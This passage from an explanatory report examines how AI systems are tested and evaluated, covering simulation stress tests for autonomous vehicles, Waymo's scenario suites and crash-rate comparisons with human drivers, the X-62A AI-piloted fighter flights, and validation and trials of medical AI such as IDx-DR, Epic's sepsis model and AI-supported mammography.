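None of these percentages is a failure rate for the truck. The 2,000 runs without a failure show only that the rate under the assumed errors is below about 0.15%, and the searches were designed to find failures. Adaptive stress testing tended to find the same kind of collision repeatedly. The diffusion model found only nine collisions, but they were more varied and more plausible. In four, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

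An analysis of 300 of the collisions found by adaptive stress testing showed that errors in a vehicle's reported position mattered more along the road than sideways, and that the collisions fell into three groups. These patterns give engineers something to fix. But the search could change only the reported position of one vehicle, so it could not show what the truck does if its sensors miss that vehicle entirely.

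Other recent work tries to make searches more complete, because a search can find one group of failures but miss another, or waste runs on the harmless situations in between. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses a network that converts simple random numbers into scenarios and can run in reverse. Searching among those numbers produced samples that matched separate groups of failures more closely. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) measures how much of the set of failures a search has covered, and gives error limits that hold for a finite number of runs.

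### Tests without a right answer

A simulator can detect a collision easily because it tracks where everybody is. With photographs of real streets, somebody has to label every pedestrian before testers can check the car's outputs. *Metamorphic testing*, which the computer scientist T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, avoids the labelling by comparing the outputs for two related inputs. For example, sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), so if a program gives clearly different results for 1.2 and π − 1.2, at least one is wrong, even if we don't know the sine of 1.2.

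Testers can do the same with a pedestrian detector. If it finds a woman in a photograph, it should still find her after they darken the picture slightly or move her a few centimetres to the left. They can run millions of these comparisons without labelling anything. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a similar check, though not under this name, for programs that sort unlabelled data into groups. Testers add a little random noise or a few bad data points and see whether the groups change much.

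Testers of a non-deterministic system have to compare rates over repeated runs. Suppose a self-driving car yields to a woman in a light coat in 98 of 100 runs, but in only 80 of 100 when her coat is dark. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the coat's color probably affects whether the car yields.

As with local robustness, a system can pass a metamorphic test while being consistently wrong, like a detector that never finds anybody. Testers can also choose the wrong relation. For example, a test that required a car to drive at the same speed in heavy rain as in dry weather would penalise good driving, because the car should slow down in the rain. Metamorphic testing replaces the labels with a partial specification, which somebody still has to validate.

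### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's collision-avoidance tests cover situations in which another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and the car has to brake or swerve at once. To pass, the software must do at least as well as a computer model of a sober driver who is watching the road. Waymo fitted the model's response times to recordings of drivers. For each scenario, Waymo simulates the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, although a real driver would have to choose one of these in advance. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of serious injury risk when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

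Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo employees, describe the tests the company ran before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. They began with the scenario library for Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, and looked for ways the new areas differed. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely in San Francisco, so they added scenarios in which somebody breaks out of a crowd. They also added one in which a pedestrian jumps from the back of a delivery truck. The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving pedestrians or cyclists. Many used sensor recordings from a test track, and engineers could alter the other road users' positions or speeds to make a collision more likely.

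Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, its software had to cause no more collisions or serious injuries than the model driver. The software met this standard, but Kusano and colleagues do not report the number of collisions, so an outsider cannot tell by what margin.

Waymo ran the driver model at several response times and added scenarios to any group whose results did not distinguish slower drivers from faster ones. In Mayo's terms, this makes the suite a severe test for slow reactions, but it could still be a weak test for other flaws, such as failing to recognise a person in a wheelchair.

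Waymo also chose the scenarios, set the model's response times, built the simulator and judged the results. The suite leaves out sensor failures and the risk that hard braking causes a third vehicle to hit the car. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) presents these tests as just one of the company's programmes. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, so they cannot predict a crash rate, which has to come from driving on real roads.

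Waymo checked its simulator in two ways. It repeated the evaluation about ten times with the same software, because messages between software modules can arrive in a different order on each run. The collision score for a group of scenarios typically changed by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group, or about five or six scenarios in a group of average size. Waymo also re-created about 70 scenarios on a test track, using soft mannequins that the car could hit safely, and the simulator predicted at least as many collisions as occurred on the track.

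However, 70 track tests cannot support a very strong claim about the simulator. Even if the tests were a random sample of scenarios and the simulator had never been too optimistic in them, it could still be too optimistic in about 4% of all scenarios. The sample was not random either, because a mannequin can stand in for a pedestrian but not for a lorry at full speed. More simulated runs would not help, because if the simulator does not reproduce the way glare blinds a camera, no number of runs will include a crash caused by glare.

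Someone also has to interpret the results. One new Waymo release had more simulated collisions with crossing pedestrians than the previous version. It braked earlier and harder, whereas the old version braked lightly and passed close by. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious, and the group still met the standard, so it did no further testing. That may well have been right, but the company accepted a worse score because it preferred how the new version drove.

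Waymo keeps its scenario library largely fixed so that it can compare one release with the next, and uses other simulations to look for unknown failures. A search that adapts to each release would make such comparisons difficult. But engineers can gradually tune the software to a fixed library. A regulator could reduce this tuning, and the company's control over what is tested, by using secret scenarios of its own.

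### An AI pilot with people aboard

The US military has tested AI pilots in a real fighter, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. In December 2022, developers loaded AI software they had built in simulation and flew it over several days. According to DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, the flights showed that AI can control a full-scale fighter jet. By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights, and DefenseScoop (2024) reports that it flew against a live aircraft that month.

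The teams made the dogfights harder in stages, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to attacks in which the two jets approached each other nose to nose. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other. A human pilot flew the opposing F-16. Two more pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor its systems and switch between AI programs. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they never had to take over.

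Between flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code in total, or nearly 5,000 per flight. Engineers could replace one AI program with another in minutes. This let them apply each flight's lessons quickly, but it also means that the 21 flights did not all test the same system. Even if they had, 21 flights without a takeover would show only that pilots need to intervene in fewer than about 13% of flights.

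The Air Force Research Laboratory concluded that the project proved that the safe use of non-deterministic AI "is possible within aerospace". The flights support this claim for AI flown under close supervision, but they do not show that the AI would be safe alone, because the aircraft always had a safety pilot aboard. This matters because, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the work will inform a planned fleet of more than a thousand drones, which will have no pilot aboard to take over. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme at DARPA, described its purpose more modestly, as demonstrating that "we can safely test these AI agents". He and the head of the test pilot school declined to say how often the AI had won.

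### Current military guidance

The Pentagon published two guidebooks for its testers in 2025, one on AI and one on autonomous systems. It advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. Conventional test plans sample a few points and assume that performance changes smoothly between them. Neural networks don't always behave that way, so these plans tend to make a system look more predictable than it is. The Pentagon recommends adding searches in which the result of each test determines the next one.

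It is also cautious about simulation. A faithful simulation should run the system's actual software in real time, with realistic sensor data. Even then, it may lack a real-world feature that people would never notice but that affects the network. Testers can compare the simulation with live tests, but live tests cover only a small part of the conditions. Where no live data exist and the system may behave erratically, the department says no current method can validate the simulation. This is a problem because testers most need simulation for situations that are too dangerous to test live.

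A runtime guard can limit the harm from failures that the tests missed, but testers must then also check whether the guard detects in time that the AI is unreliable, whether the switch to the backup works, and whether the backup can do the job.

The Department of Defense recommends that tests of autonomous systems start with small experiments on single components and build up to the complete vehicle, with substitute vehicles for early trials. It also expects testing to continue after the military accepts a system. Testers would monitor the system in service, regularly rerun difficult scenarios, and have a dedicated team try to make it fail.

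## Crash records of driverless taxi fleets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, enough to compare their real crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than people would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Federal rules require the company to report its crashes, so counting them is fairly easy. Estimating how many crashes people would have had is much harder, and most disputes about the 82% concern that estimate.

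### Building a human benchmark

Data on human drivers' crashes come mainly from police reports, and people rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. Driverless-car companies have had to report much smaller crashes because, from 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, required them to report any crash that involved actual or alleged damage. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Waymo therefore bases its main comparison with human drivers on crashes that injured somebody or set off an airbag.

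In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of injury-free crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, unless the driverless car struck something or crashed on its own. Waymo (2025) then stopped using crashes reported under NHTSA's order to compare its damage-only crash rate with that of human drivers, because no data on human drivers use a reporting threshold that depends on the car's role in the crash.

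The crash rates for the fleet and for human drivers must also use the same unit. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet operator counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Using 1.9 would make a fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers look nearly 80% worse.

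People also fail to report many crashes to the police, including an estimated 32% of those with injuries, according to NHTSA. Analysts correct for this by dividing the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo applies this correction to crashes with any injury, but not to those with airbag deployments or serious injuries. The 32% is a national estimate, and reporting habits differ between cities. Without the correction, Waymo's injury rate would be 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%.

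Finally, taxis don't drive on the same mix of streets as everyone else. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2 per million. For a taxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5 per million, the rate people would have on that mix of streets. Waymo reweights human crash rates this way, using a map of where its cars drive. It leaves out freeways and counts only passenger vehicles. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. People crash more often late at night, so if taxis do more of their driving then, the benchmark is too low.

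### Waymo's results through June 2026

The results cover Phoenix (92.1 million miles), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million). The crash counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The 95% intervals reflect random variation in Waymo's counts but not uncertainty in the human benchmark.

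| Worst outcome for anyone in the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.011 (0.002–0.032) | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

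Waymo's advantage is largest at junctions, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. They had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and usually the other driver fails to stop. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), from the newsletter Understanding AI, reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

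The figure for serious injuries is the most important and the least certain, because it is based on only three crashes. If the fleet's true average over this distance were 8.8 serious crashes, it would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and if the average were 0.6, it would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. The plausible range is therefore 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which is between 85% and 99% fewer than the 58 expected.

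The count could also rise, because Waymo classifies an injury as serious only if the police did, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. The previous results, through December 2025, also imply three serious crashes, since they showed 35 fewer than expected, a reduction of 92%. The fleet then drove about 100 million more miles without another confirmed serious crash. At its earlier rate, the chance of this was about one in five, so it may be luck, but some police reports may also be missing. Even if ten more crashes turned out to be serious, the total of 13 would still be 78% below the expected number.

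Waymo went further when it announced the results, saying that at least 841 people had avoided injury. This assumes that each mile its taxis drove replaced a mile somebody would otherwise have driven. Some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed home, and taxis also drive empty between trips.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a research body funded by American insurers. In its study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for differences in reporting by removing from the driverless cars' record the crashes that people would not have reported, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human rate.

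The three researchers began with 1,692 federal reports from all companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded incidents on private property, those with a human driving and those that weren't really crashes, which left 736. They read the description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo.

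| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

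The 95% interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The IIHS press release *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that the Austin sample is small. Two crashes in 555,000 miles there are compatible with any rate from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. By June 2026, after 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo's injury rate there was 84% below the company's own benchmark.

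The 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82% mainly because it includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%.

In San Francisco, the comparison between Waymo and human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. More than half of the police-recorded crashes by human drivers there involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that San Francisco's police record few minor crashes. Waymo says this is a systematic problem in California and stopped displaying its own comparison of police-reported crashes partly for that reason. When only injury crashes are counted, the gap between Waymo and human drivers in San Francisco widens from 35% to 76%, but the 76% figure is based on only five Waymo crashes.

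The human drivers in IIHS's San Francisco figures also drove across a much wider area, including Oakland, while Waymo's taxis drove mostly in the city. IIHS's human injury rate for the region is 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71, more than five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest probably comes from the choice of streets. Waymo's reweighting may go too far, but its taxis' rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is still 47% below IIHS's uncorrected figure, so the taxis have an advantage there under either benchmark, though its size depends on which one is used.

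### What the record says about deaths

Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles without a death once seemed impractical, but Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American road death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At those rates, we would expect three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

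At least one person has died in a crash with a driverless Waymo during that time. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of one that was turning into a car park, and the collision threw the rider into the path of another car. With one death in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's death rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles. That is above the national rate, so the record does not show that Waymo's rate is lower.

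However, the national rate is a poor benchmark for city taxis, because it includes freeways and country roads. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison. In the areas they studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. At that rate, a fleet would be in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's true count is one, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below the human one. That conclusion is too fragile to rely on, because one more crash could overturn it: a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 6% chance of two or fewer. Waymo also considers the mileage too small for a separate comparison of deaths.

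Only three crashes with serious injuries or deaths have been confirmed, which is indirect evidence that fatal crashes are also rare. But a fleet could avoid most ordinary crashes and still have an unusual fault that kills people, and 271 million miles is too short to rule out such a fault.

More people will die in crashes involving Waymos as the fleet grows, even if the software never causes a death. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The crash happened after the cut-off date and outside the five cities, but comparisons of this kind count every crash regardless of fault, for both Waymo and human drivers.

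### What the comparison leaves out

Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, so the results apply only to other roads. IIHS also excluded freeways, where 22% of the human crashes in its data took place. Waymo is expanding onto freeways, but neither comparison shows how safe it is there.

Empty cars are a more serious complication, because a taxi with nobody aboard has fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study, 31 were empty. Six of those 31 crashes involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people aboard. At the rate for occupied cars, about 29 of the 64 crashes would have had such an outcome. That is 0.58 per million miles, still about 60% below the human rate of 1.49.

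*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares how often fairly serious crashes injure somebody. The share was 66% for human drivers, 28% for driverless cars and 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars. Any correction for empty cars is rough because occupied taxis may take different routes. Airbag deployments are a useful check because, according to Waymo, its cars' airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard. They deployed 95% less often than the benchmark predicts.

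The cars can ask a remote worker for help in a confusing situation, so some people doubt that they are driverless. Waymo says that these workers supply information and that the software does the driving. The crash rate reflects the whole service, including its remote staff, so the present record would be weaker evidence about the safety of a service with far fewer remote workers per car.

The software has also changed many times during these 271 million miles, although more than a third of the miles come from the first half of 2026, so old software does not dominate the average. Waymo is now introducing a new generation of its system and a new vehicle. The company defends combining versions by saying that safety researchers often do so, as in studies of automatic braking, and that dividing the miles would leave too few crashes to analyse. The combined record is good evidence that Waymo's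 past releases were safe on average, but weaker evidence about the next one.

A company with a large fleet can at least detect some bad updates quickly. In early 2026 Waymo's cars drove about 17 million miles a month, over which they would typically have had about 11 injury crashes. An update that doubled that rate would probably be obvious within a month. But serious injuries occurred only about once every five months at that mileage, so it could take years to notice that their rate had doubled.

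Waymo also chose the outcomes and built the benchmarks itself. Its methods have passed peer review, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. Without any of Waymo's adjustments, its injury rate of 0.67 is still 55% below the uncorrected human rate of 1.49 in the IIHS study.

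Even IIHS had to rely on Waymo for its mileage and crash descriptions. Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than fivefold to produce an 82% reduction where none existed, which is hard to believe. The descriptions are a greater concern. Jang had a language model read the companies' reports and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only 7. Jang attributes this to the way operators word their reports. Researchers who use these descriptions to judge fault could make the same mistake, but counts of injuries and airbag deployments depend on them much less.

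Another criticism is that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that a fleet isn't necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than people do. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way. Comparing a fleet with drivers of newer cars is easier. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

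Crash rates also leave out some of the problems driverless cars cause. In March 2026 a passenger reported that a Waymo had reached the edge of its Miami service area and stopped across a highway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes while other cars swerved around it. Crash rates also exclude cases where a driverless car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

Waymo's comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. The rule is consistent, but it leaves out harm that a car causes by stopping in a bad place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it wasn't equipped to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Two minutes later, an SUV trying to get past it hit a pickup truck, which broke through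 a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo reported the crash but doesn't count it in the comparison. Only 2 of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed were of this kind, so including them would hardly change the overall rate.

### Other operators

No federal rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive. Waymo does so voluntarily, but Teoh and colleagues found that other companies publish little or no mileage data. This makes it impossible to calculate comparable crash rates for them. The table covers the period from August 2025 to mid-March 2026. For the American companies other than Waymo, it includes crashes with a safety driver aboard.

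| Operator | Crashes reported | Published mileage |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 78 with an injury or airbag deployment | Regular totals for each city |
| Zoox | 5 with an injury | Not enough for a crash rate |
| May Mobility | 2 with an injury | Not enough for a crash rate |
| Tesla | None with an injury | Not enough for a crash rate |
| Apollo Go (China) | No public crash data | A company total of over 118 million driverless miles |

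Tesla's clean record is impossible to interpret without knowing how many miles its taxis have driven. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin, where Tesla runs its taxis, is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. By the 3/n rule, about 920,000 miles without an injury crash would show that a fleet has a lower rate than that. But a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have an 85% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. Tesla also removes nearly all the important details from its federal crash reports, including the description of what happened, so outsiders can't judge the crashes individually.

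Jang partly works around the missing mileage by comparing how often vehicles strike and are struck in rear-end crashes. Every two-car rear-end crash has one vehicle that strikes and one that is struck, so the ratio for human drivers as a group is exactly 1. For driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, it was 0.12, or about one strike for every eight times another vehicle hit them. Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.14, with an interval of 0 to 0.45 because there were so few crashes. Other companies' cars therefore also seem to run into the vehicle in front less often than other vehicles run into them. But this method can't show how often driverless cars crash, and a car that brakes abruptly and gets hit more often would also have a low ratio. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month and location, separating driverless from supervised miles.

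## Trials and hospital studies of medical AI

Waymo has to estimate how human drivers would have done in its taxis' place. Medical researchers can avoid such an estimate by randomly assigning patients to care with or without an AI system and comparing the two groups. Such trials are slow and expensive, and most medical AI reaches hospitals on weaker evidence.

### From stored scans to patients' health

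The cheapest kind of study runs the system on stored scans or records for which doctors already know the diagnosis. Researchers usually report the system's *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Good results may hold only at the hospital that supplied the data, so researchers next test the system on records from hospitals that had no part in its development (external validation). In a prospective study, they recruit patients first and then run the system in working clinics, where some photographs are blurred.

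A system can do well at all three stages without improving anyone's health, for example if it detects only what the doctor had already noticed. Researchers can test for this with a randomised trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without the system. Few AI devices have been tested this way, according to an August 2026 article titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

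Random assignment makes the two groups in a trial alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured. Women with a family history of cancer, for example, are equally likely to be assigned to either group, and the confidence interval allows for any imbalance that arises by chance. Waymo, by contrast, could adjust its benchmark for the choice of streets but not for the time of day. A taxi company could randomise by sending each customer either a driverless car or a human driver at random. But randomisation doesn't ensure that the patients in a trial resemble those at another hospital, or that next year's software resembles this year's.

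### An eye test in ten clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. IDx-DR looks for this damage in photographs of the eye. In 2018 it became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor checking the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the main evidence, a prospective study that the manufacturer paid for.

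An outside firm locked the software before the study began and kept the results from the manufacturer until the end, so nobody could adjust it during the study. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the AI after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and expert readers graded these without seeing the AI's answers.

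Among the 819 patients with complete results, the system detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87% sensitivity) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (90% specificity). The manufacturer had discussed targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity with the FDA. The 95% interval for sensitivity is 82% to 91%, so the true figure could be below the target, though formally the study only had to show that it was above 75%. The system gave no result for another 33 patients because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower the sensitivity to 83%, although a clinic can send such patients to a specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which eye doctors detected between 33% and 73% of cases by examining patients directly.

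An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on stored images. Part of the drop probably reflects *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which developers train or test a system and those in which people use it. In the clinics, beginners took the photographs and the patients were ordinary visitors. But the 97% was also too high because the laboratory study had a weaker test oracle. Its experts graded the same flat pictures that the AI received, so they didn't count swelling that those pictures could not show. The specialist photographs in the clinics revealed some of that swelling and covered more than twice as much of the retina.

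### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. According to McNemar in *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, Epic's information sheet listed an area under the curve (AUC) between 76% and 83%. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scoring would give 50%.

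In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 27,697 of their own patients and found an AUC of 63%. Only 12% of the model's alerts were correct. It raised alerts for 18% of patients yet missed 67% of those with sepsis, according to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions.

One likely cause is the way Epic defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, told TechTarget that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a doctor intervened. The model's inputs also included antibiotics, which doctors order when they suspect an infection. The model could therefore do well in Epic's own tests by detecting the doctors' suspicion. A later study supports this explanation. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports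 that accuracy was 87% over the whole hospital stay, 62% before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides defined sepsis differently. In engineering terms, the model passed verification but failed validation. It predicted sepsis as Epic had defined it, which was of little use to a doctor trying to catch sepsis early.

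The other likely cause is distribution shift between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external studies of the model have found AUCs from 47% to 83%. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic objected that the Michigan team had not calibrated the model for local patients. This may be fair, but it also means that a hospital can't rely on the developer's figures if it uses the model without calibrating it first.

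A model that detects sepsis equally well in every hospital will still be more useful in some than in others, because a larger share of its alerts are right where sepsis is more common. If it catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients, 31% of its alerts will be right in a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, but only 11% in one where 2% do.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a newer international definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had all tuned it beforehand.

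| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 82% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 85% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 90% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 92% | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. But the threshold that catches 60% of cases is 37 at Emory and 14 at Michigan, so a hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many more patients than it expected. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. The figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, 30% of Michigan's cases.

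The alerts may also have inflated the model's measured accuracy. Researchers counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the hospitals switched versions, so any inflation was probably small. They did not study whether the model saves lives. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

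### Breast screening with and without AI

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over some of that work. The software, Transpara version 1.7, scored each mammogram for risk. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the software also marked suspicious areas for them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. This rate reflects patients' health better than accuracy on stored images does, because interval cancers are those that screening failed to catch in time.

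| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be chance. The researchers had set out to show only that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and the trial narrowly met that standard. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, cites an earlier analysis of the trial, in which AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

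The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret. In that earlier analysis, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, or about 75 more cancers in the AI group. Yet that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them earlier may help, but some might never have harmed the woman. The panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Settling this would take a much longer comparison, ideally of deaths.

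### When the next version arrives

When Gommers and colleagues published their final results in January 2026, hospitals had been able to buy a successor, Transpara 2.1, for over a year. Its developer had changed the network's architecture and added training data from more clinics and makes of scanner. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions on 117,709 stored mammograms from Norway.

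The new version was better overall, giving the top risk score to 689 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 642 for the old version. But 11 of these cancers lost their top score while 58 gained one. Among 200 interval cancers, 24 lost the top score and 23 gained it, so the total fell by one. If a hospital assigned a second radiologist only to mammograms with the top score, the update would remove the second radiologist for 35 women with cancer and add one for 81 others.

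Most hospitals would accept that exchange. However, the comparison used stored images, so it can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores or whether the new version would pass the trial. The old version passed with an upper limit of 18% against a permitted 20%, which leaves very little room for radiologists to become less careful. The randomised result is still good evidence that this way of organising screening can work, and the stored images give some reason to expect the same of the new version, but together they are weaker evidence than a new trial.

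The maker of IDx-DR ran a new study when it developed a successor for a cheaper, handheld camera that covers less of the retina. The study enrolled patients at eight primary care sites in 2023, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. Running a new study is practical for a test that takes minutes and gives a result the same day. It is less practical when the study has to count interval cancers, which takes about two years.

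### A language model in Kenyan clinics

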